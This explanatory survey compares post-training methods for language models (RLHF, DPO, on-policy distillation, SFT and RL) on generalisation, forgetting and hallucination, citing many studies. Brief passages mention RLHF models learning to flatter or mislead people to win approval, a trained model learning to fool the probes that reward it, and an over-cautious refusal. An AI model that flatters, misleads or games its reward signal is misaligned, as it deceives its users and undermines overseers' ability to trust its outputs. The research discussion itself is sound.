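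The evidence partly supported a fourth explanation, that reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately than policies do. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than policies used as reward models, and DPO policies were the least accurate. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. But this doesn't explain why the ordinary reward models did better, since all of them started from the same model and were trained on the same comparisons.

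### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues suggest that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy that produces routes has to know which way to turn at every junction. DPO learns a rule for writing directly from the comparisons, because the probability it gives a token has to reflect everything that might follow. RLHF first learns a simple rule for judging, and then only has to consider policies that are best according to some simple rule of that kind.

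This would resolve the puzzle without violating the data processing inequality. The reward model adds the assumption that a fairly simple rule explains people's choices, but no new information about people. If the assumption is right, the same comparisons can train a better model. With unlimited comparisons, the assumption would be unnecessary and the gap should close. The gap showed no sign of closing in these experiments, though the full dataset had only about 93,000 comparisons.

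Some evidence supported the premise. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

The researchers then tried to eliminate the gap with two tests in which writing a summary should be about as easy as judging one. In the first, the models wrote summaries of just two words, and online training added at most about one point of win rate. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, a formula that measures how far a summary repeats the words of a human-written reference in the same order. Judging by this formula requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test, even though the models could still improve, as a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

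Both results match the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A two-word summary leaves little room for the policy to change or for errors to build up, so several rival theories would also predict a small gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have learned too little about the reference summaries to be a useful guide. The judgements came from GPT-4o in the first test and from a formula in the second, so neither test involved human preferences. All this evidence comes from one task and from models that were small by 2025 standards. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

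### The same data in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tested the role of the data more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They compared online and offline training on summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, was used in place of human raters. The policies and the preference models that guided the online training had 770 million parameters. As in the Pythia study, both approaches used the same loss, here IPO, a relative of DPO.

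Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four tasks, and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap.

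They then saved every pair of responses from an online run, with its label. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, changing only when the policy trained on each pair, most of the advantage disappeared on every task except chat.

This result counts against the simple-judge hypothesis. All the shuffled labels came from the same preference model that guided the online run, so any benefit of its simplicity should have remained after the shuffling. A loss that raises the probability of one response and lowers that of another seems to work best on responses that the policy is currently likely to generate. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy no longer generates achieves little, and may disturb other responses instead.

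Tang and colleagues also replaced the contrastive loss with ordinary SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still beat the original offline data on most tasks, but training on the online data in shuffled order now worked about as well. SFT therefore depended on which responses were in the dataset but hardly at all on when the policy saw them. This helps explain why rejection sampling works in large, infrequent rounds.

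The researchers trained the SFT model offline on pairs written by the fully trained online policy. These responses were much better than the original data, but the resulting model was barely better than the SFT model. Pairs in which at least one response came from the SFT model worked best. Geng and colleagues did improve a model with pairs from other models, so responses from elsewhere can help, but they may need to be closer to what the policy already writes.

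The offline policies ranked the recorded pairs correctly 60 to 70% of the time, as their loss trained them to do. The online policies ranked them no better than chance, yet produced better responses. Using larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

Training doesn't have to be perfectly on-policy. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, and performance dropped only when the researchers shuffled it over longer stretches. With verifiable rewards, slightly old data didn't harm Beam's training either, whereas Limite 1B's reward collapsed after too many updates on each batch. Tang and colleagues conclude that an offline algorithm is effectively online if the developer keeps refreshing its data. Teams therefore have to decide how often to refresh the data.

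### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation also trains on the model's own responses, but it has a different source of feedback. The model in training, called the student, writes a response. A stronger teacher model then reads the response and computes the probability that it would have given each token, based on the same preceding text. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_S ‖ π_T), at each position, where π_S is the student and π_T is the teacher. In the common version, which Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, use, each token gets the advantage

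Aₜ = ln π_T(yₜ) − ln π_S(yₜ)

and the update works like any other policy gradient. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the advantage is −1.10 and the token becomes less likely. If the numbers are the other way round, the advantage is +1.10.

The teacher gives a 1,000-token response 1,000 separate scores, one for each token, while a reward model or an answer check gives only one score for the whole response. The teacher can lower the scores for the step where an argument went wrong and leave the other scores almost unchanged. This is online imitation learning with a model in place of the expert.

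On-policy distillation also resembles RLHF, whose objective amounts to reducing the reverse KL divergence between the policy and a target distribution, as the first section showed. Distillation reduces the same kind of divergence, with the teacher as the target. The RLHF target's token probabilities are impractical to compute, but a teacher model outputs its own whenever it processes a text.

SFT on a teacher's responses reduces the forward divergence, KL(π_T ‖ π_S). Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they favour different compromises when it can't. Suppose a teacher gives responses A and B a probability of 0.49 each and a bad response, C, 0.02. Here are two imperfect students:

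| Student's probabilities for A, B and C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL strongly favours the second student, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the probability. Reverse KL slightly favours the first, which almost never produces B but also rarely produces C. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends reverse KL for skills such as fixing bugs, where one good method is enough. However, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that reverse KL makes students less varied than their teachers and makes learning unstable where the teacher is uncertain.

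### What the student picks up

The student can learn only from tokens it samples, which protects it from some of the teacher's mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes a teacher that wrote a wrong ID. After 42 training steps with forward KL, the student departed from the real IDs in 12.3% of 2,400 samples, but with reverse KL it never did. The student had almost no chance of sampling the first wrong token, so the high probability the teacher gave that token never affected the reverse-KL training. For the same reason, a useful behaviour that the student never samples is hard to teach this way.

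Students seem to learn a manner of reasoning more than a set of answers. Li and colleagues trained students on three sets of 25,000 maths problems: problems the teacher solved in all four attempts, problems it never solved, and a random selection. All three sets led to nearly the same accuracy. A single reward for correct answers would have been far less useful on problems neither model could solve, because every attempt would have scored zero.

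Li and colleagues got the best results when the teacher and student descended from the same base model, which mattered more than the teacher's strength. A 14-billion-parameter teacher from a different base model was clearly more accurate than a related 7-billion-parameter one but produced a much weaker student. With a related teacher, training on maths problems alone also raised programming scores.

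The benefit of training on the student's own responses is smaller in comparisons that keep the teacher the same. In *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had lost general ability after fine-tuning for role play. They used the original model as one teacher and the role-play model as another. Off-policy distillation raised the average general score from 30.9 to 42.1, and on-policy distillation raised it to 43.8. The role-play score was 40.3 with off-policy distillation and 42.9 with on-policy distillation. The teachers therefore produced most of the general recovery even without the student's own responses. The researchers gained another 5.3 points on the general tests, more than on-policy data had added, by training on the two goals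 in separate steps and selecting the prompts where student and teacher differed most.

### Costs and faults of on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation needs no reward model or value model, but the student still has to generate text and a large teacher has to process all of it. Comparing the two models' full distributions also takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one model's probabilities for a 10,000-token response take up 3 GB at 16-bit precision. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses only the token that the student sampled, because the full comparison would not fit in memory during training. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the top 16 tokens at each position.

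Scoring a single token takes little compute but can mislead. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the update depends on one log-ratio, and that a teacher which splits words into tokens differently may penalise correct text. It recommends comparing the teacher and student on several of the teacher's likely tokens instead. *What Broke & Why* advises using only teachers with the same tokenizer as the student, which rules out many teachers. Both models must also use the same chat format, or the program will compare the wrong positions without reporting an error.

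The teacher's guidance also gets worse when the student makes mistakes. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), a teacher given a wrong line of reasoning splits its probability between continuing it and correcting it. The student rarely samples the first words of a correction, so reverse KL gives the correction too little weight. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) likewise reports that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into a student's response. Errors can therefore still compound even though the student trains on its own mistakes, because the teacher may not provide useful guidance on correcting them.

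When a student model learns from several teachers, the teachers can interfere with one another. Developers often send maths prompts to a maths teacher and programming prompts to a programming teacher, hoping to combine their strengths. Li and colleagues found that each teacher's influence spreads beyond its own prompts, so changing the mixture improved some abilities and worsened others. One maths teacher that was weaker than its student at science lowered the student's science score below where it started, whether the prompts were about maths or science. Chen and colleagues found that the updates for general ability and for role play mostly pointed in opposing directions.

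In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. With distillation, the students improved quickly, but their performance then levelled off or declined, especially when teacher and student came from different model families. With reinforcement learning, they improved more slowly but kept improving. Drawing more responses per prompt did not help distillation, so noisy sampling was probably not the cause of the plateau or decline. Adding the two losses together did not prevent the later decline.

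They had more success using the teacher only to divide the reward among tokens. An automatic check determines whether a response is good, and for good responses the teacher's probabilities determine which tokens get more of the reward. With a Qwen3-8B teacher that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average from 46.3 to 59.0, while distillation alone raised it to 56.0. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student from another family, the average rose from 31.7 to 40.0, compared with 35.3 for distillation alone. The method used no human comparisons, so these results don't show whether a teacher's token scores would add as much to a reward model trained on them.

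## Which method generalises, which forgets, and which narrows the output

Most of the experiments so far tested models on prompts similar to those in training. Users also send prompts that no developer anticipated, so it matters whether what a model has learned carries over to them. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose skills it had before or start giving nearly the same answer every time. The slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises, popular since 2025, comes from experiments with verifiable rewards. An earlier test with human comparisons gave more mixed results.

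### New inputs under human feedback

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model on two tasks, using LLaMA 7B. For summarisation, they trained on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit posts and human comparisons, then tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they used the AlpacaFarm models, whose reward model had also learned from human comparisons. They tested these models on new instructions similar to those in training, on AlpacaEval, which mixes instructions from other datasets, and on instructions with several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 judged each response against a reference answer.

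RLHF beat SFT on all five test sets, but a model can score higher everywhere without generalising better. If one model's win rate drops from 60% to 45% on unfamiliar inputs and another's drops from 40% to 25%, both have lost 15 points and generalise equally well by this measure. RLHF and SFT lost about the same amount from Reddit posts to news articles, and from familiar instructions to AlpacaEval. RLHF lost much less than SFT only on the multi-step instructions. However, when GPT-4 compared the two models' responses directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, so whether RLHF generalises better depends partly on the measure.

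The reward model generalised well from Reddit to news. It predicted 75.8% of people's choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% of their choices between news summaries, though people also agreed with one another less about the news summaries. The performance of best-of-16 sampling dropped as much on news as that of SFT. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the drop came from the SFT model that generated the samples, and that the reward model still selected well among them.

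The multi-step result suggests that human feedback helps most with unusual requests. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one set of 7-billion-parameter models judged by GPT-4. RLHF models also tend to write longer responses, which GPT-4 may have favoured.

### Less varied answers

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, used a separate model to measure how much the summaries differed in meaning, and used another to look for contradictions between them. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the rate of contradictions hardly differed.

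RLHF summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, a sign of what researchers call mode collapse, where a model comes to write in one style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model and didn't show this effect, so the reward model can't be the whole cause.

The formula for the RLHF target shows why some narrowing is likely. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r / β), and Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose two summaries start out equally likely and one scores 0.2 points higher, meaning people would prefer it 55% of the time. The ideal policy would turn this slight preference into near certainty, producing the higher-scoring summary exp(4), or about 55, times as often as the other. PPO may stop well short of the ideal policy.

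Kirk and colleagues found that raising β reduced variety further and also lowered quality, although the same formula implies that it should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The objective can't explain this result, so something in the training process probably also narrows the output.

SFT affects variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their results leave out any variety the base model lost during SFT. They also found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. Later work examines variety in viewpoints, in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026),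 and variety under training with verifiable rewards, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026).

Narrower output does little harm when a user wants one good summary. It matters more for fiction, for generating varied attacks to test another model's safety, and for rejection sampling, where the best of 16 near-identical responses is hardly better than the first. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be better for these uses.

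### Card games and street directions

The slogan comes from the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who used an automatic check as the reward. In their first task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the model was told this in the prompt. The second task was to follow written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly right".

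Each task had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, the researchers also tested with the same rules but different pictures, training on black suits and testing on red ones, and training on New York routes and testing on routes in other cities. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute for both in the tests with new rules.

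| Test (scores in %) | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

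RL raised every score, while more SFT lowered them all. RL's gains were large when the pictures changed but small when the card values changed, and on new card values the model still failed about 85% of the time. After a wrong answer, the model could try again with the checker's message added to the prompt. RL raised the score on new card values by only 0.48 points with one round of checking, but by 5.99 points with ten rounds and the same computing budget. RL evidently taught the model, in part, how to use feedback.

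Chu and colleagues still needed SFT before RL. When they applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer to reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did learn without SFT, but it started from a different base model. RL also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT.

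*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task and tested it mostly on others. RL alone did best, SFT followed by RL came next, and SFT alone did worst. The paper's proposed explanation is that SFT had fixed the model in one form of response, which RL only partly undid. So although a little SFT can make RL possible, a lot of it can limit what RL achieves.

### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

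In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT failed because of its training examples. They repeated the card game with different models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of familiar puzzles. It solved none when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4.

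The researchers then kept the renamed moves in the prompt but accepted only the old words as answers. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It had learned to play Sokoban but was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training. To fix this, the researchers replaced the move names with random words in each training example and varied the face-card values in the same way. They also tried demonstrations that included reasoning before the answer.

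| Qwen2.5-7B, percentage solved | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards 11 to 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 0 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 89 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT with reasoning | 80 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT with both | 98 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 69 | 10 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule uses the numbers 11, 12 and 13, which never appeared as card values in training, so the model has to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the instruction. Reasoning, rather than prompt variety, improved performance on this rule.

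The evidence for varied prompts is strong because the correct Sokoban moves came from a search program, not an RL-trained model. The evidence for reasoning is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues generated the reasoning with Qwen3-8B after training it by RL on the same tasks. Their best SFT models were therefore trained on the output of an RL-trained model. Their RL baseline was also weak in places. After RL, a Llama model solved only 43% of even the familiar Sokoban puzzles, though it did beat every SFT version on five-card hands.

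### Training time, data and model size

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some studies may have stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, maths scores had risen, but instruction following had got worse and other subjects had gained little. After eight passes, the model had improved well beyond maths. Its scores rose from 37.5 to 55.1 on LiveCodeBench (programming), from 44.1 to 63.3 on GPQA Diamond (science), and from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval (instruction following).

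Repeating training examples seems to help with long reasoning. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Ren and colleagues could still overtrain the model, but clear damage appeared mainly when they combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

The quality of the demonstrations made at least as much difference. Training on the same maths questions with short, human-written solutions, some of them missing steps, lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 20.4 and the IFEval score to 52.8, both below the base model's. Training on long reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the MATH-500 score from 77.8 to 91.5 and also helped with programming. The game involves little mathematical knowledge, so the model had probably learned habits such as checking its work and going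 back after a mistake. Model size mattered too, as a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse when trained on the same maths data.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same questions for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on other tests were mixed. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because they didn't match total compute and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. SFT also used a teacher model more than twice the size of the student.

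RL may generalise better partly because it skips the hardest examples. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if every response to it is wrong, whereas SFT still trains the model to copy the demonstration. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as input. They had it classify each training photograph eight times, then ran SFT separately on the photographs it always got wrong and on those it sometimes got right.

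| SFT data | Accuracy on similar photographs | Accuracy on artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| No further SFT | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Always wrong before training | 85.3% | 43.3% |
| Sometimes right before training | 85.5% | 58.7% |

Including the hard examples in SFT did not improve results on familiar photographs and made them much worse on unfamiliar ones. SFT without those examples generalised better than GRPO with automatically checked rewards. A developer can filter out the hard examples without running RL, although this requires sampling from the model and checking the answers.

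### Matching the number of responses

Comparisons between SFT and RL usually give both methods the same questions, but RL generates several responses to each question, while SFT often gets only one demonstration. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems using GRPO with verifiable rewards, drawing eight responses per problem. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on maths tests, and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of general reasoning in subjects such as science and planning.

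For SFT, they used responses from either the RL-trained model or Qwen3-14B, a larger model. With one correct response per problem, SFT matched RL on maths but did worse on general reasoning. They then matched the two methods more closely:

| What SFT and RL had in common | SFT examples | General reasoning after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| The problems | About 15,000 | Below RL |
| The problems solved at least once during RL | About 10,000 | Below RL, but better than with all the problems |
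| The number of correct responses | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| The total number of responses | About 138,000 | As good as RL or better |

The largest set contained about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, and these still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these contained correct steps. They also had a model label the methods used in each solution and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and the SFT models then used those methods more often on questions outside maths.

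The best SFT model beat RL on general reasoning, but 90% of its training data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. The result shows that the SFT loss can pass on what a model learned through RL, including the ability to generalise, if the set of examples is large enough. DeepSeek's distillation results also support this. The result doesn't show that a developer could skip RL, because most of the examples depended on it. SFT in this experiment was an extra stage after RL and needed additional compute.

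Some of RL's ten-point gain may also come from giving answers in the right format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give. The RL-trained model scored 45.7%, while the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B response per problem scored 1.1%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the grader often failed to find an answer. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about three of the ten points.

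None of these replies to the slogan used human comparisons. The lessons about varied prompts, longer training and careful filtering concern SFT itself, so they probably apply whatever reward a developer uses later. It is less certain whether SFT could also copy an RLHF model's ability to generalise. If this depends on rare responses, and RLHF makes responses less varied, even a very large sample from an RLHF model may contain too few of them. These experiments did not test this.

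### Forgetting

Training on a new task can damage skills a model already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They ran each method with many settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well, and measured older skills on six standard benchmarks.

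Scores on earlier tasks hardly changed when the model learned a new task with RL, but they fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in the maths experiment, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the earlier ones. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same difference.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the starting model, measured by KL(π₀ ‖ π). This is the KL divergence from the first section with the starting model and the trained policy swapped. A developer can measure it without testing any old skills. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34 to 58%. In the language-model runs, it explained 71%, which is still a strong relationship.

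Training on the model's own responses tends to keep it close to where it started. In the three-response example, the model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong. The closest policy that is always correct drops A and keeps the ratio of B to C, giving 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Its KL divergence from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is 0.69. If every demonstration is C, SFT moves the model to 0, 0 and 1, which is also always correct but has a KL divergence of 1.61, more than twice as large.

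Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest correct policy. They also tested whether RL causes less forgetting because it makes wrong answers less likely, as another group had proposed. On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct responses caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that made wrong answers from another model less likely caused about as much forgetting as SFT. At least on this task, the source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether training discouraged wrong answers.

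However, SFT does not always cause more forgetting than RL. In the toy experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when the researchers trained on the correct labels that would change the model least. SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL. Ren and colleagues' results also suggest that some early losses are temporary, since their model's instruction following fell at first and later rose above its starting level. This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks, because they started from base models, which had not yet had the instruction training that later SFT might erase.

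It is doubtful that RL's advantage carries over to human feedback. A right-or-wrong check gives every correct answer the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by moving further once it is always correct. A reward model can keep giving higher scores as the policy moves further, and the proof does not cover that case. In Huang and colleagues' two failed PPO runs, the policy drifted very far from the SFT model even though it trained on its own responses.

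InstructGPT's alignment tax, a drop in performance on some standard benchmarks after RLHF, is another reason to doubt that training on a model's own responses protects its old skills. However, Ouyang and colleagues measured the drop against the original base model, so it doesn't show whether RLHF causes more or less forgetting than SFT. Since the protection is uncertain, developers using RLHF still have to test old skills directly.

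## Effects on truthfulness, flattery and safety

One well-known argument for RLHF is that SFT teaches models to make things up. John Schulman of OpenAI made this argument in a 2023 talk, and *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) developed it in more detail. But RLHF trains models for people's approval, so they may learn to flatter or mislead people. Both methods can also make a model less safe.

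### Why demonstrations may teach guessing

Suppose a demonstration answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". If the model already knows this, SFT trains it to retrieve what it knows. If it doesn't, SFT still trains it to produce the answer. The model may memorise just this one fact, which does little harm, but it may also learn to name a plausible place whenever someone asks where something is. Goldberg argues that developers can't avoid such examples because they don't know which facts the model has.

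Conversely, demonstrations of "I don't know" train a model to withhold the answer if it knows it. Copying a stronger model's answers can cause both problems, since the two models know different things. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story.

A reward can treat the two cases differently without anyone knowing in advance what the model knows. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

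expected score of answering = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and an admission of ignorance 0, a model gains from answering only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. At 90% likelihood, answering scores 0.7 points on average. At 50%, it scores −0.5, so the model does better to admit ignorance. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 9 points would move the threshold to 90%. With no penalty, guessing would always be at least as good as abstaining.

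For this to work, something inside the model has to track how likely an answer is to be right. Reinforcement learning can then make guesses less likely in the situations where they usually lose points. The model also has to say "I don't know" sometimes, or there is nothing to reward, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with SFT first. He warns that the scores are hard to get right and that a model may overuse the phrase. InstructGPT was too cautious when it refused to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin.

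One reader objected to Goldberg's claim by citing InstructGPT's results, in which the SFT models made up facts less often than the RLHF models. Those results covered tasks where the answer should come from text in the prompt, so they don't test the claim, which is about a model's own knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning on unknown facts. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times with varying example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

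The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. But after 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. Learning unknown facts of one type, such as where places are, also lowered accuracy on other types, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that weren't based on what it knew.

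They also tried a remedy that needed no reinforcement learning. In a training set where half the facts were unknown, they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know".

| Training set, at the best stopping point | Questions answered | Correct when answering | Average under the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 100% | 43.0% | −0.71 |
| Unknown answers replaced | 58.7% | 61.8% | −0.09 |

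The last column applies the +1, 0, −2 rule to their figures. Relabelling reduced right answers from 43% to 36% of all questions, but it also cut wrong answers from 57% to 22%. SFT can therefore teach a model to admit ignorance, which contradicts Goldberg's claim that this requires reinforcement learning. However, the developer must first find out what the model knows, which took more than 15 million model calls for this dataset. The answers were also short enough to check automatically, whereas the claims in a long essay would be much harder to sort into known and unknown.

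*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that may explain why relabelling works. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response resembles the responses in its training data to questions it didn't know the answer to. It therefore invents confident answers if those responses stated facts confidently, but can admit ignorance if they did.

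### Guessing or forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts it knew. This is a different fault from guessing at facts it never knew, and may have a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented places and the countries they were supposedly in. Some names mixed parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned all the invented facts with either kind of name. After training on a million of these facts, their accuracy on real places they had known fell by up to 39 points with the realistic names, but by at most four with the codes.

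Kaplan and colleagues think the new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer about Milan toward Greece. As they made the names more like codes, the loss shrank step by step from 10.3 points to 2.1. If fine-tuning had only taught the model to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have done similar damage.

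This is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence on Schulman's argument, because the model could already answer the test questions and he was concerned with what a model does when it can't. Fine-tuning could both cause interference among known facts and encourage guessing about unknown ones.

Adding a KL penalty to SFT can reduce interference, giving it some of the protection against drift that RLHF has. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalized the model for moving away from that copy while it learned new facts. The loss of old facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well. The penalty also helped with ordinary instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts was 85.2% with the penalty and 79.5% without it, and chat quality was slightly higher with it.

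### A direct comparison on hallucination

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning as ways to reduce false claims in long answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The researchers worked at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Their reward came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, rather than from human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the examples used to train the probes.

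One pair of probes found claims in the model's answer that were probably false. The model then had to stand by each flagged claim, withdraw it or correct it, and another pair of probes scored the result. A good correction could earn up to 0.95, and a good withdrawal a little over 0.6. Like Goldberg's graded scores, this scheme gave less credit for admitting an error than for giving the right answer. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which made it harder for the model being trained to learn to fool them.

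For SFT, the researchers trained on data they had collected for the reward probes. The number of training steps matches the roughly 176,000 corrections and withdrawals that Gemini marked as successful. The original model wrote all of these, so the SFT run was probably a form of rejection sampling on nearly on-policy data.

| Reduction in false claims | Repairs inserted into the answer | Repairs kept separate | Fewer false claims before any repair |
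|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.4% | 9.6% | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 31% | 10% |

Reinforcement learning did much better, but the gap was smaller when repairs were inserted into the answer. An inserted repair makes the model more careful in the text that follows, and even the untrained model achieved about 31% with the detector and inserted repairs. The 58% also includes a small gain from choosing the best of 32 repairs each time.

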